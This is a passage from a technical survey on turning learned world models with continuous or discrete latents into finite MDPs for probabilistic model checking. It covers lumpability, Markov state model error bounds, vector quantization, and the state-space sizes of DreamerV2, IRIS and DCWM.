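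The true mean is 60 steps. Counts from runs that restart whenever the walker reaches the last pair reproduce it exactly. Counts from one long uninterrupted run give 36, because that run also includes the walker's journeys back from the target, when it enters the third pair from the target's side. The walker is on each side of that pair equally often in the uninterrupted run, but twice as often on the side away from the target in the restarted runs. A latent MDP built from a simulator that carries on after a collision can therefore give a misleading mean time to the next collision.

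### How the merged probabilities depend on the policy

The transition probability that counting estimates is a weighted average,

T(j | i, a) = Σ_x w(x) P(j | x, a),

where x runs over the hidden positions inside cell i, and w(x) is the share of the visits to i, among those where the policy took action a, that were at x. In a continuous space an integral replaces the sum. The original model fixes P, but the policy that gathered the data determines w. If that policy takes the dangerous corridor nine times out of ten instead of half the time, the merged probability of a fall rises from 0.1 to 0.18, though neither corridor has changed.

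*Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh et al., 2021) gives an example with four states, two actions and deterministic transitions. Two of the states share an abstract state, z_B. Under a policy that picks actions at random, the action a₀ appears to lead from z_B to another abstract state, z_A, with probability 0.5, but the probability is 1 if the agent has just come from z_A.

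A fixed weighting of the latent states within each discrete state is accurate on average for the policy that gathered the data, but it isn't reliable for other policies. This matters most when a model checker chooses the policy, because the policy it chooses can change the weights.

### Finer cells and longer histories

One remedy is to use smaller cells. Four cells of width 0.25 make the two-cell example exact, because each contains only one visited position. With noisy dynamics, smaller cells reduce the error but don't eliminate it, and each cell may have too little data, as with the finest *DeepStellar* grids.

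Another remedy is to include past cells in the state. Remembering one previous cell also makes the two-cell example exact, because "A after A" always leads to B, and "B after B" always leads to F. *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012) calls a chain k-lumpable if the merged process becomes Markov once the last k cells are known. With 256 clusters and three actions, remembering one previous cluster and action allows up to 196,608 combinations. Many of these never occur in practice, and selective splitting, as in CASTLE, avoids others.

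Sometimes no fixed amount of history is enough to make the model Markov. In the four-state example from Allen and colleagues, an agent can enter z_B and stay there for any number of steps by repeating an action. The result of then taking a₀ still depends on where the agent came from, so the model would need an arbitrarily long history.

### Longer time steps

Markov state models usually rely on a longer lag time, chosen so that the process's position within a cell no longer affects where it goes next. Aristoff and colleagues describe the ideal lag as much longer than the time a molecule needs to settle within a cluster and much shorter than the time it takes to leave. They add that there may be no single lag that satisfies both requirements for every cluster.

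In the two-cell example, a lag of two steps works. From either position in A, the process is in B two steps later, and from either position in B, it fails within two steps. The finite model then correctly predicts failure after two double steps, but it makes no prediction for step 3. A two-step lag can also miss failures. A process at 0.75 fails on the next step and may restart on the one after, so a program that reads every second state would record a move from B to A. To avoid this, the program must treat F as permanent when it counts transitions.

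Actions add a problem that the chemists do not face. Either the action stays fixed throughout the long step, or the model needs a rule for what the policy does during it. The analysis then excludes policies that react faster than the lag, and those may be the ones that avoid the collision.

Long lags also use up data. A run of 100,000 steps contains only 1,000 non-overlapping intervals of 100 steps. Overlapping intervals use every step, but Prinz, Wu and colleagues (2011), in *Markov models of molecular kinetics*, warn that these are not independent, so treating them as independent makes the estimated uncertainty too small. *A convergent discretisation method for transition path theory for diffusion processes* (2019) notes that the choice of lag is heuristic in practice. *Galerkin Approximation of Dynamical Quantities using Trajectory Data* (2018) points out that estimates of the mean time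 to reach a target eventually grow in proportion to the lag, and proposes adding earlier observations to each data point as an alternative to lengthening the lag.

### An error bound for Markov state models

Prinz and colleagues illustrate the error with a particle moving randomly in a landscape with two valleys, A and B. The particle starts in A. After 250 time steps, its probability of being in B is 0.05 in both the simulation and a two-state Markov model with a lag of 250 steps. After 500 steps, the true probability is 0.088, but the model gives 0.095. A particle that has only just crossed is still near the ridge and can easily slip back, but the model treats it as if it had settled in B.

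Sarich, Noé and Schütte (2010), in *On the Approximation Quality of Markov State Models*, proved a limit on how large this error can become. Let E(k) be the worst-case difference, over all starting distributions, between the true and predicted distributions over cells after k lags. (They measure it with a squared-error norm weighted by the stationary distribution.) Then

E(k) ≤ min{2, C} · λᵏ, with C = (mδ + η) · [√m · (k − 1)δ + η(1 − ηᵏ⁻¹)/(1 − η)].

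The influence of the starting point fades through many separate processes, some slow, such as crossing the ridge, and some fast, such as settling within a valley. The user chooses the number m of slow processes that the model should reproduce. The slowest of these shrinks by a factor λ in each lag, and η is the corresponding factor for the fast processes divided by λ. The quantity δ is the largest error from approximating the slow processes with functions that are constant inside each cell. Better-placed cells reduce δ, and a longer lag reduces η.

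For one two-valley landscape with m = 1, Sarich and colleagues calculated that the slow process decays at a rate of 0.201 per unit of time and the fast ones at 16.363 or more. Suppose that δ is 0.05 and we want the bound at time 5. With a lag of 0.1, k is 50, η is 0.199, and the bound is about 0.25. Raising the lag to 0.5 reduces k to 10, η to 0.0003, and the bound to about 0.008. More cells also allow a shorter lag. To keep the error below 0.1, Sarich and colleagues needed a lag of about 0.3 with two cells, but only about 0.15 with five.

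The position of the cells matters as much as their number. When Sarich and colleagues divided the landscape into equal intervals, adding cells sometimes increased δ. When they placed each new boundary where it reduced δ the most, the cells clustered around the ridge. Prinz and colleagues found the same in their own landscape, where estimating the slowest timescale to within 3% required a lag of about 2,000 steps with two cells and about 500 with six cells whose boundaries were near the ridge. In a landscape with three valleys, 25 cells around scattered centres did worse than three cells that matched the valleys, because some of the 25 extended across a ridge.

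In a latent MDP, the ridge corresponds to the moments when a robot could still either recover or crash. These states are rare, and k-means can represent rare states badly.

The bound doesn't directly apply to a learned world model. It requires the slow and fast processes not to mix, which Sarich and colleagues can guarantee for reversible dynamics, where in the long run moves from x to y are as frequent as moves from y to x. Reversibility is a reasonable assumption for a molecule in thermal equilibrium, but not for a robot heading for its dock, which moves toward the dock more often than away from it. The bound also doesn't account for actions, and it weights states by the stationary distribution, so rare states have little influence. *An approximation theory for Markov chain compression* (2025) derives error bounds without assuming separate timescales, but also for chains without actions.

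### Testing for the Markov property

The standard test compares two ways of predicting several lags ahead. If T(τ) is the matrix of transition probabilities for lag τ, then a Markov process satisfies

T(τ)ᵏ = T(kτ).

The left side is the finite model's prediction for k lags, and the right side comes from counting transitions over that longer interval. Comparing the two is the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, which *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (2026) describes as central to the theory of Markov state models. The two-cell example fails the test at k = 2. Two steps after starting from A, the finite model predicts A, B and F with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, but the runs are always in B.

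Because real data are noisy, Prinz and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions with the data for a few important probabilities, such as the chance of being in a given valley after kτ, and checking whether they agree within statistical error. They tested their two-valley models on a run of a million steps. With two cells, the predictions were clearly wrong at a lag of 100 but good at 500. With six cells, they were already within the error bars at 100. A Markov state model of a small peptide, with 1,000 clusters and a lag of 2 nanoseconds, also passed this test for all six long-lived groups of shapes they examined.

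The test is weak at very long times, where almost any partition passes because the stationary distribution is correct even when the path towards it is wrong. It is also weak for abstract states with little data, which pass easily because their error bars are wide.

To apply the test to a latent MDP, one can fix a latent policy, run it in the original model, and compare the two sides for the resulting chain. Passing under one policy is little evidence that the chain would pass under another. A simpler check is to take all the steps with the same abstract state and action, group them by the previous abstract state, and compare the distributions of next abstract states across groups. In the two-cell example, a step from A leads to B exactly when the previous state was also A.

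### Training a latent space to be Markov

Allen and colleagues address the problem before any clustering, by training the encoder so that an abstract state contains everything the agent's history reveals about the original state. If this holds for every latent policy, the abstract process is Markov. This requirement is weaker than bisimulation, which must also cover policies that distinguish between merged states, but stricter than requiring the next abstract state to be predictable, which even a constant encoder satisfies.

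Two conditions are together provably sufficient for the abstract states to be Markov. First, a pair of consecutive abstract states must reveal as much about the action between them as the original pair of states does. Second, knowing the current abstract state must change the probability of the original next state and the probability of its abstract version by the same factor.

Each condition gives a training loss. One small network is trained to predict the action from two consecutive abstract states, and another to distinguish real consecutive pairs from shuffled ones. The action loss alone is not enough, since the abstraction in the four-state example is not Markov even though every transition between abstract states identifies its action.

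In a 6 × 6 grid world, an agent that saw only noisy images and used the trained encoder learned as well as one given its true position. Training the encoder on the action loss alone worked about as well, so this experiment gives little evidence for the second condition. Allen and colleagues also added their losses to an existing method for image-based control tasks. The agent learned faster in four tasks and slower in one.

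These experiments measured rewards, not multi-step probabilities. The encoder also produces continuous vectors, and dividing its latent space into cells brings back the lumpability problem, because a process that is Markov on the vectors may not be Markov on the cells.

### Which merges preserve values

A merge can destroy the Markov property and still give the right answer to one question. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sort merging rules by what the merged states must have in common. From the strictest to the loosest, the requirements are:

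- the same rewards and the same transition probabilities to abstract states (bisimulation)
- the same value for each action under every policy
- the same value for each action under optimal play
- the same best action, with the same value
- the same best action only.

Under all but the last rule, an optimal policy for the merged MDP is also optimal in the original.

The looser rules preserve much less than a safety analysis may need. Suppose that from one state, whatever the robot does, it collides on the next step with probability 0.729 and otherwise reaches the dock. From another state, it always collides in exactly four steps. At γ = 0.9, both states have a discounted reachability of 0.656, so a rule based on optimal values can merge them, even though the undiscounted probability of a collision is 0.729 from the first state and 1 from the second.

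*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) extends this to states that are only similar. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, no value exceeds 1/(1 − γ). If merged states have optimal action values within ε of each other, the optimal action values in the merged and original MDPs differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Running the merged MDP's best policy in the original loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in value. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 2, and the highest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 200, which is useless because no value can exceed 100.

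These limits hold for any weights w inside the cells, so they do not depend on which policy gathered the data. But using this rule requires knowing the optimal values of the original model, which the finite model was supposed to provide.

Comparing rewards and transition probabilities directly avoids that circularity but gives a much weaker bound. If they differ by at most ε between merged states, the loss is at most 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of original states. The bound grows with N because the rule limits the difference for each successor state separately, and many small differences can add up. With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 original states, the bound is about 18,000, while the highest possible value is 10. In a continuous latent space N is infinite, so a useful bound has to compare whole distributions.

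## How do networks learn discrete codes while they train?

Clustering divides the latent space after training has fixed it. A network can instead learn discrete latent states during training, so that the encoder and the dynamics model adapt to the cells. The encoder then outputs a code from a finite set, so φ needs no separate clustering step.

### Gradients through a rounding step

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, a measure of the network's error, and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Rounding breaks this procedure. Both 1.30 and 1.31 round to 1, so a small change in the input leaves the output unchanged and the derivative is zero. At 1.5 the output jumps and the derivative does not exist. *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh, 2016) describes the same problem for choosing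 the largest of several numbers. An encoder whose output goes through such a step receives a gradient of zero, so gradient descent cannot train it.

The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator. The program rounds as normal when computing the output, but treats rounding as having derivative 1 when computing gradients. Suppose the loss is (round(x) − 2)² and x is 1.3. The rounded value is 1, and the derivative of the loss with respect to that value is −2. The estimator passes −2 back to x unchanged. A gradient step of size 0.2 then moves x to 1.7, which rounds to 2 and brings the loss to zero.

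*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces the straight-through estimator to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The estimator is biased. Its gradient has the right sign for a single layer of neurons but may have the wrong sign when it is propagated through several layers.

### Vector quantization

van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, used this estimator to train the VQ-VAE, an autoencoder with a learned list of K code vectors e₁, …, e_K, called a codebook. The encoder produces a vector z, and the program replaces it with the nearest code:

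k = argmin_j ‖z − e_j‖, z_q = e_k.

The decoder reconstructs the input x from z_q. The training loss has three terms:

L = −log p(x | z_q) + ‖sg[z] − e_k‖² + β‖z − sg[e_k]‖².

Here sg ("stop gradient") means the program treats the quantity in brackets as a constant when it computes gradients. The first term is the reconstruction error. It trains the decoder, and also the encoder, because the straight-through estimator copies the gradient at z_q back to z. The second term moves the chosen code towards the encoder's output, much as k-means moves a centroid towards its vectors. The third term, the commitment loss, pulls the encoder's output towards the code. Without it, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codes could follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that results hardly changed for values between 0.1 and 2.

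Suppose z = (0.8, −0.3) and the codebook contains (0, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The squared distances are 0.73, 0.13 and 4.93, so the network replaces z with the nearest code, (1, 0). The second loss term is 0.13, and a gradient step on it with learning rate 0.1 moves the code to (0.96, −0.06). The commitment loss is 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.0325, and its gradient, which is a quarter as large, pulls z towards the code. The other two codes do not move.

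The VQ-VAE used 4.67 bits per dimension to describe small photographs, only slightly more than the 4.51 used by an autoencoder with continuous latents and less than the 5.14 used by an earlier method of training discrete ones. But the encoder usually produces many codes per image. For images of 128 × 128 pixels, van den Oord and colleagues used a 32 × 32 grid of codes from a codebook of 512, so the latent state of one image is a combination of 1,024 codes.

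### Codebook collapse

A code moves only when it is the nearest code to some encoder output. In the example, (−1, 1) does not move as long as every encoder output lies closer to another code, and the network may never use it. Codebook collapse occurs when training ends with only part of the codebook in frequent use. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that this problem can be worst for large codebooks.

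Codes can fall out of use during training even if they start out well placed. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) considers a codebook that k-means has fitted perfectly to the encoder's initial outputs. As training changes the encoder, its outputs drift. The selected codes follow them, while the others fall behind until they are no longer the nearest code to any output.

The usage rate, which is the share of codes that the encoder uses at least once, is a poor measure of collapse. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) therefore adds perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the code frequencies, which measures how evenly the encoder uses the codes. If one of four codes accounts for 97% of the vectors and the others for 1% each, the usage rate is 100%, but the perplexity is only about 1.2, close to the value of 1 for a single code.

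There are many ways to bring unused codes back into use. Some programs reset them to recent encoder outputs, and others periodically recompute the codebook by clustering or add noise during training so that more codes get selected. The method in *NSVQ* (2026) counts how often the encoder uses each code in a pass through the data and replaces rarely used codes with copies of active ones, optionally adding a little noise. Once the commitment loss has not reached a new low for ten passes, the method freezes the encoder, so that the remaining training fits the codebook to encoder outputs that no longer change.

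Collapse matters for a latent MDP mainly because fewer codes have to represent all the states, so they merge states that a fuller codebook would separate. Unused codes are harmless unless the learned dynamics can reach them, a risk Hudák and colleagues warned about.

### Finite scalar quantization

Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, avoid collapse by not learning a codebook at all. Their method, FSQ, squeezes each coordinate of a short vector into a fixed range and rounds it to an integer. For an odd number of levels L_i, coordinate i becomes

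c_i = round(⌊L_i/2⌋ · tanh(z_i)),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The number of possible codes is the product of the levels, so three coordinates with three levels each give 27.

With five levels for the first coordinate and three for the second, the earlier vector z = (0.8, −0.3) gets the code (1, 0), one of 15 possible codes. The first coordinate gives 2 × tanh(0.8) = 1.33, which rounds to 1, and the second gives tanh(−0.3) = −0.29, which rounds to 0. The first coordinate would round to 2 only if z₁ exceeded 0.97. These boundaries are fixed, so the encoder has to learn to put its vectors on the right side of them. The straight-through estimator passes the gradient through the rounding step, and training needs no codebook or commitment loss.

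In an image generator, Mentzer and colleagues compared a learned codebook of 1,024 codes with an FSQ grid of 1,000. The encoder used 81% of the learned codes and all of the grid. Image quality was almost the same, at 4.51 for the learned codebook and 4.53 for FSQ on a measure where lower is better. In a separate test on smaller images, the learned codebook began to do worse above about 1,000 codes, while FSQ could still use larger codebooks.

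Using all codes equally often spreads information across the grid, but the training loss determines which information the codes represent. A network trained with a reconstruction loss may use many codes for wallpaper and none for the distance between a robot and the wall.

### Categorical codes

An encoder can also output probabilities π₁, …, π_k for k categories and draw one category at random. The code is then a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the chosen category and 0 elsewhere. The random draw and the choice of a single category both block gradients.

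The first has an exact solution. Draw a number U_i uniformly between 0 and 1 for each category, compute g_i = −ln(−ln U_i), and choose the category with the largest ln π_i + g_i. This selects category i with probability exactly π_i, and all the randomness now comes from the g_i, which do not depend on the network. For the second obstacle, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison and colleagues independently proposed replacing the winner with a smooth approximation:

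y_i = exp((ln π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((ln π_j + g_j)/τ).

Lowering the temperature τ brings y closer to a one-hot vector. For the fast robot's step, with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for crossing, docked and collided, suppose the random draws are g = (0.5, 0.9, −0.3). At τ = 1, y is (0.67, 0.29, 0.04). At τ = 0.5 it is about (0.84, 0.15, 0.00), and at τ = 0.1 it is (1, 0, 0) to three decimal places. Other draws can give a different category the largest entry. At any temperature, "collided" has the largest entry in 10% of all draws.

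Lowering the temperature τ makes the samples closer to discrete but makes the gradients vary much more from one draw to the next. Jang and colleagues usually start with a high τ and lower it during training, though never to zero. They also describe a straight-through version, which uses the one-hot vector for the output and the smooth y for the gradient. On images of handwritten digits, the smooth version reached a loss of 101.5, the straight-through version 107.8, and the best of the other estimators they tested 107.0.

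The smooth version is risky if the model must later be made finite. During training, the decoder receives real numbers such as 0.67 and 0.29, which can carry far more information than a choice among three categories. When van den Oord and colleagues trained with a related smooth version of vector quantization, the decoder learned to undo the smoothing, so no real quantization took place. A latent MDP has to use the hard codes, so its error has to be measured with them too.

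### Binary codes

With two categories, the formula reduces to a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Let α be the odds that a bit equals 1 and U a uniform random number. The relaxed bit is

b = σ((ln α + ln U − ln(1 − U))/λ),

where λ is the temperature. If the bit has probability 0.75 of being 1, α is 3. With U = 0.4, the sum inside the brackets is ln 2, so b is 0.667 at λ = 1 and 0.999 at λ = 0.1. Rounding b gives 1 with probability 0.75 whatever the temperature. Maddison and colleagues show that at temperatures of 1 or below, the distribution of b has no peak between 0 and 1, which makes it harder for the network to hide a precise real number there.

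A vector of m bits has 2ᵐ possible values, so 13 bits give 8,192 abstract states. Delgrange and colleagues use relaxed bits for the abstract states of their latent MDPs and the Gumbel-softmax formula for the actions. They chose these codes so that they could verify the resulting MDPs, whereas the world models below use discrete codes for other reasons.

### World models with discrete codes

DreamerV2 (2020) made discrete latents popular in world models. It replaced its predecessor's Gaussian latent states with one-hot samples from categorical distributions, and it beat Rainbow, then a leading algorithm without a world model, on Atari games. IRIS (2022) instead used a VQ-VAE codebook to turn each game image into a sequence of codes. As *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) explains, a network can then learn to predict the next code by classification, the way language models predict the next word.

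Neither result showed that discreteness itself was responsible. In the bachelor's thesis *Understanding the Effects of Discrete Representations in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mitrea (2024) notes that Dreamer's developers offered four hypotheses without settling on one. Mitrea trained discrete and continuous models on recorded play from a simplified, deterministic version of the game Breakout, then used each for planning. The model with 16 categorical variables of 16 classes scored lower than the one with 128 continuous coordinates and was much harder to train, although it predicted unseen transitions better. The experiment covered only one small game, with three training runs per model, but it suggests that discrete codes do not always help.

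Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed comparison in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*. They built the Discrete Codebook World Model (DCWM) to test discrete codes on simulated robots, where TD-MPC2, a model with continuous latents, had clearly outperformed DreamerV3. Their conference slides show that the three models differ in more than their codes.

| Model | Latent states | Encoding | Dynamics | Reconstructs observations |
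| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Discrete | One-hot | Stochastic | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 (2023) | Continuous | None | Deterministic | No |
| DCWM (2025) | Discrete | Codebook | Stochastic | No |

DCWM's encoder outputs 512 pairs of numbers, or 1,024 pairs for the hardest robots. FSQ rounds each pair to one of 5 × 3 = 15 codes, and the full list of codes is the latent state. Given this state and an action, the dynamics network outputs 15 probabilities for each of the 512 positions. It predicts the positions separately, so a single step cannot represent correlations between them. Training runs the model forward for five steps, sampling codes with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, and penalizes the model for giving low probability to the codes that the encoder assigns to the real observations. A second loss term penalizes errors in predicted reward.

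To choose an action, a planner tries hundreds of three-step action sequences in the model. At each step it averages all 15 code vectors, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one, because sampling adds noise to the comparison between plans. The average usually isn't one of the 15 codes, so the model that controls the robot usually leaves its discrete state space after one step. A latent MDP built from the sampled codes would describe a different process from the one the planner uses.

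Scannell and colleagues tested the system on 80 tasks, 30 with simulated bodies in the DeepMind Control Suite, 45 with a robot arm and 5 with a model of human muscles. Overall it matched TD-MPC2 and outperformed DreamerV3. Its clearest advantage over both was on the humanoid and the dog, whose observations have 67 and 223 numbers. The researchers tuned the exploration noise and one other training setting for some tasks, which may have improved the system's results.

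DCWM and DreamerV3 both use discrete codes, so comparing them provides little evidence about the effect of discrete codes. Giving DreamerV3 the FSQ codes did not improve it, while making DCWM reconstruct its observations prevented it from learning some of the hard tasks. Reconstruction is therefore the more likely cause of DreamerV3's poor results.

Better evidence comes from experiments that changed one part of DCWM at a time on 20 of the tasks. With the same squared-error loss and deterministic dynamics, the agent learned from less data with FSQ codes than with continuous vectors. Stochastic dynamics trained by classification improved the results further. Classification with deterministic dynamics did not bring the same gain, so Scannell and colleagues attribute the gain to random sampling during training. Stochastic dynamics in a continuous latent space sometimes helped on the control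 suite but did far worse on the robot arm. Using DCWM's latent space in TD-MPC2 improved its results somewhat on ten control-suite tasks and left them about the same on ten robot-arm tasks.

They also replaced FSQ with a learned codebook of 256 codes in four tasks, and FSQ did as well or better. The learned codebook came close only when they adjusted the planner to each task, because averaging worked better for the walking humanoid while sampling worked better for a reaching arm. Averaging makes more sense with FSQ, where neighbouring codes have neighbouring values.

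### Codebook, one-hot and label encodings

A network can receive the same code in several forms. In DCWM's set of 15 codes, the second code is the vector (−0.5, 1) in the codebook encoding, the number 2 in the label encoding, and a list of 15 numbers with a 1 in second place and 0s elsewhere in the one-hot encoding. The codebook encoding preserves order along two axes, while labels place the codes on a single line and one-hot vectors are all equally far apart.

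When Scannell and colleagues gave the dynamics network labels or one-hot vectors, the agent failed to learn. They therefore kept the codebook encoding for the dynamics and varied only the input to the networks that predict reward, estimate value and choose actions. Agents given labels often needed more data and struggled on the humanoid walking task. Agents given one-hot vectors needed no more data than those given the codebook encoding, except on the humanoid task, but they trained much more slowly. With 512 positions, the one-hot input has 7,680 numbers, compared with 1,024 for the codebook encoding.

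A model checker would return the same results for all three encodings, because renaming the states of an MDP changes none of its probabilities. The encoding affects only how well a network learns those probabilities.

### Recent models with discrete and continuous latents

The best-known line of discrete world models has since returned to continuous latents. Its latest version, Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), compresses video frames into continuous vectors and predicts them by gradually removing noise. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, though it did so in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes. Hafner and colleagues tested a dozen design choices one after another but did not compare continuous with discrete latents. Dreamer 4's success therefore shows that such a model does not need discrete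 codes, but not that they would have made it worse.

Other recent work includes both discrete and continuous latent spaces. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) represents latent states as bit vectors so that search algorithms can plan over them. *world2vec* (2026) describes latent motion with a differential equation, which requires a continuous space. Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, map observations to continuous vectors, although all four had worked on DCWM. The survey *World Models* (2026) finds that most successful world models use continuous latents. It includes the whole Dreamer line in that group, and *Agentic World Modeling* also classifies DreamerV3 as continuous, but Scannell and colleagues call DreamerV3 discrete. They disagree partly about what to count, because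 Dreamer models up to version 3 combine a sampled latent with a continuous memory vector. This combination also affects whether such a model can be model-checked.

Researchers chose the codes in all these world models for prediction, planning or control, not verification. The training losses do not penalize giving states with different safety labels the same code, or having a state space too large to enumerate. By contrast, Delgrange and colleagues copy each label into its own reserved bit of the abstract state, which enforces their assumption that φ preserves labels.

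## Is a world model with discrete latents already a finite MDP?

A model checker usually cannot use the codes of a discrete-latent world model directly as the abstract states of a finite MDP. DreamerV2, IRIS and similar models represent each moment with a code from a finite set, but most of them have far too many codes to list, and in many the next code also depends on information that the current code does not contain.

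### The number of possible codes

In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) built DreamerV2's latent code from 32 categorical variables with 32 classes each. Any combination of classes is a valid code, so there are 32^32 possible codes, or about 1.5 × 10^48. They chose categorical latents because these beat Gaussian ones on 42 of 55 Atari games and did worse on 8.

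IRIS encodes each game frame as 16 tokens from a codebook of 512 (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022, *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*), so there are 512^16, or about 2.2 × 10^43, possible codes. Using fewer tokens would reduce this number, but even 16 are too few for some games. In Alien, the autoencoder often erased the player, switched colors and misplaced rewards, so a label such as "touching an enemy" could not be reliable on these codes. With 64 tokens, the reconstructions were correct and the agent's score rose by 36% in Alien, 121% in Asterix and 432% in BankHeist. The number of possible codes also rose, to about 2.5 × 10^173.

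Even a simple puzzle can have an enormous code space. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* uses 64 bits for a sliding puzzle with eight tiles, which has 181,440 reachable positions. That is about 100 trillion possible codes per reachable position, and the training loss encourages the encoder's outputs to spread out over them by pushing each bit to vary independently of the others.

### The number of codes a model visits

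A model can visit only a tiny fraction of these codes. DreamerV2 receives 50 million real inputs during training on a game and generates 468 billion imagined states. Even if no code ever repeated, these states would cover less than one in 10^36 of the possible codes. IRIS collects 100,000 real frames per game, and its training settings allow for about 140 million imagined ones. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) similarly notes that the number of possible codes for a policy's quantized memory is only an upper limit, because some may never occur.

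A model checker could store 100,000 states, or even 140 million, but the visited codes are not closed under the model's transitions. DreamerV2 computes its class probabilities with a softmax, which gives every class a probability above zero, so every code is a possible successor of every state. A program that follows all possible transitions would have to list all 32^32 codes.

The program could ignore unlikely classes. If three of the 32 variables have two likely classes each and the rest are nearly certain, a state has only eight likely successors, but if all 32 have two likely classes, it has 4.3 billion. The program can send the ignored probability to an extra state labeled "unsafe", so that it never underestimates the highest failure probability. But ignoring a probability of 0.001 at each step can add almost 0.1 to the computed failure probability over 100 steps.

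### Memory outside the code

DreamerV2 also has a memory, a vector h of 600 real numbers. With z for the code and a for the action, the model predicts as follows:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), then z_t ~ p(z_t | h_t).

The network combines the old memory, the old code and the action into a new memory. It then draws the new code from a distribution that depends only on the new memory. Two moments with the same code but different memories can therefore have different futures.

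In Pong, one frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. DreamerV2 receives one frame at a time, so it has to keep the direction in memory. If the code records only the ball's position, a finite model built from codes alone might predict that the ball moves left half the time and right half the time, whichever way it was moving before. The training loss allows the code to leave out the direction, because the decoder also receives the memory and the code doesn't have to repeat what the memory contains.

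A code's label can also depend on the memory. DreamerV2 predicts rewards and the end of an episode from both, so the same code may be labelled "safe" with one memory and "game over" with another.

Hafner and colleagues describe the sequence of latent states as Markovian. This is true of the pair (h, z), which they call the model state, but that pair contains 600 real numbers. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) treats even the discrete part of DreamerV3 as continuous, describing each state with 512 memory values and with 1,024 class probabilities in place of the sampled classes.

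From a fixed starting point, the memory depends only on the codes and actions that follow, so it can take only finitely many values over a limited number of steps. But different histories generally produce different memory vectors, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. With four actions and two likely codes per step, there are 35 trillion histories after 15 steps, the length of DreamerV2's imagined runs.

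The world model in IRIS is a transformer with no recurrent vector. It predicts each token from the earlier tokens and actions in a window of 20 steps. The tokens and actions are all discrete, so IRIS is technically a finite MDP if the state is the whole window. But 20 frames of 16 tokens can take about 10^867 values, before counting the actions. The policy also has its own continuous memory. *Planning in 8 Tokens* (2026) compresses each frame to 16 tokens or fewer to make planning faster, but its world model still predicts from a window of past frames.

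One can still estimate how often a fixed policy fails inside DreamerV2 by running it there many times and counting the failures. Hudák and colleagues describe an existing safety method that estimates outcomes by simulation in a Dreamer-like model. Finite models are useful mainly for questions that are hard to answer well by sampling, such as what the highest failure probability is over all policies.

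### World models without hidden memory

Some discrete world models predict the next code from the current code and action alone. Scannell and colleagues designed DCWM this way, treating each observation as the full state of the environment. DCWM has no hidden memory, but its code has 512 positions with 15 possible values each, which gives about 10^602 latent states.

| Model | Possible codes | What else the next code depends on, besides the current code and action |
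| --- | --- | --- |
| DreamerV2 | 1.5 × 10^48 | A memory of 600 real numbers |
| IRIS, 16 tokens | 2.2 × 10^43 | Earlier codes and actions in a 20-step window |
| DCWM, 512 positions | 10^602 | Nothing |
| *Discrete World Models via Regularization*, sliding puzzle | 1.8 × 10^19 | Nothing |

The sliding-puzzle model comes closest to being a finite MDP. It rounds its predictions to bits, so each code and action lead to exactly one next code. A program could start from one code and apply all four actions to every code it found until no new codes appeared. With perfect predictions and one code per position, it would stop after finding 181,440 codes. But one wrong bit could produce a code that never appeared in training, and the search would continue from there. The method also assumes a deterministic environment in which one image shows the full state, so every transition probability in the resulting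 model would be 0 or 1.

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani et al., 2026) gives each part of the code a meaning, such as "there is lava in this cell", which makes safety labels easy to define. The encoder learns to recognize these concepts in images, but people write the transition rules by hand. The method therefore does not help when the dynamics are unknown, which is the usual reason for learning a world model. The environments are again deterministic and fully observable.

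*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) handles memory by adding recent changes in the latent vector to the state, since they show which way the vector is moving. The state remains continuous, so the method verifies safety by bounding where the state can go (reachability analysis) rather than by building a finite MDP.

### Making the memory finite

One could also divide DreamerV2's memory into boxes after training. Splitting each of its 600 coordinates into just two intervals gives about 4 × 10^180 boxes. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this explosion unavoidable for modern recurrent networks, including the type DreamerV2 uses. Clustering the memory vectors gives fewer states, but the clusters need not be Markov.

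*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) first trains a recurrent network to predict observations and rewards. It then trains a discretization that maps the network's memory to a finite set of states. New prediction networks, trained together with this map, learn to imitate the original predictions using only those states. The agent uses the resulting states for reinforcement learning, not model checking.

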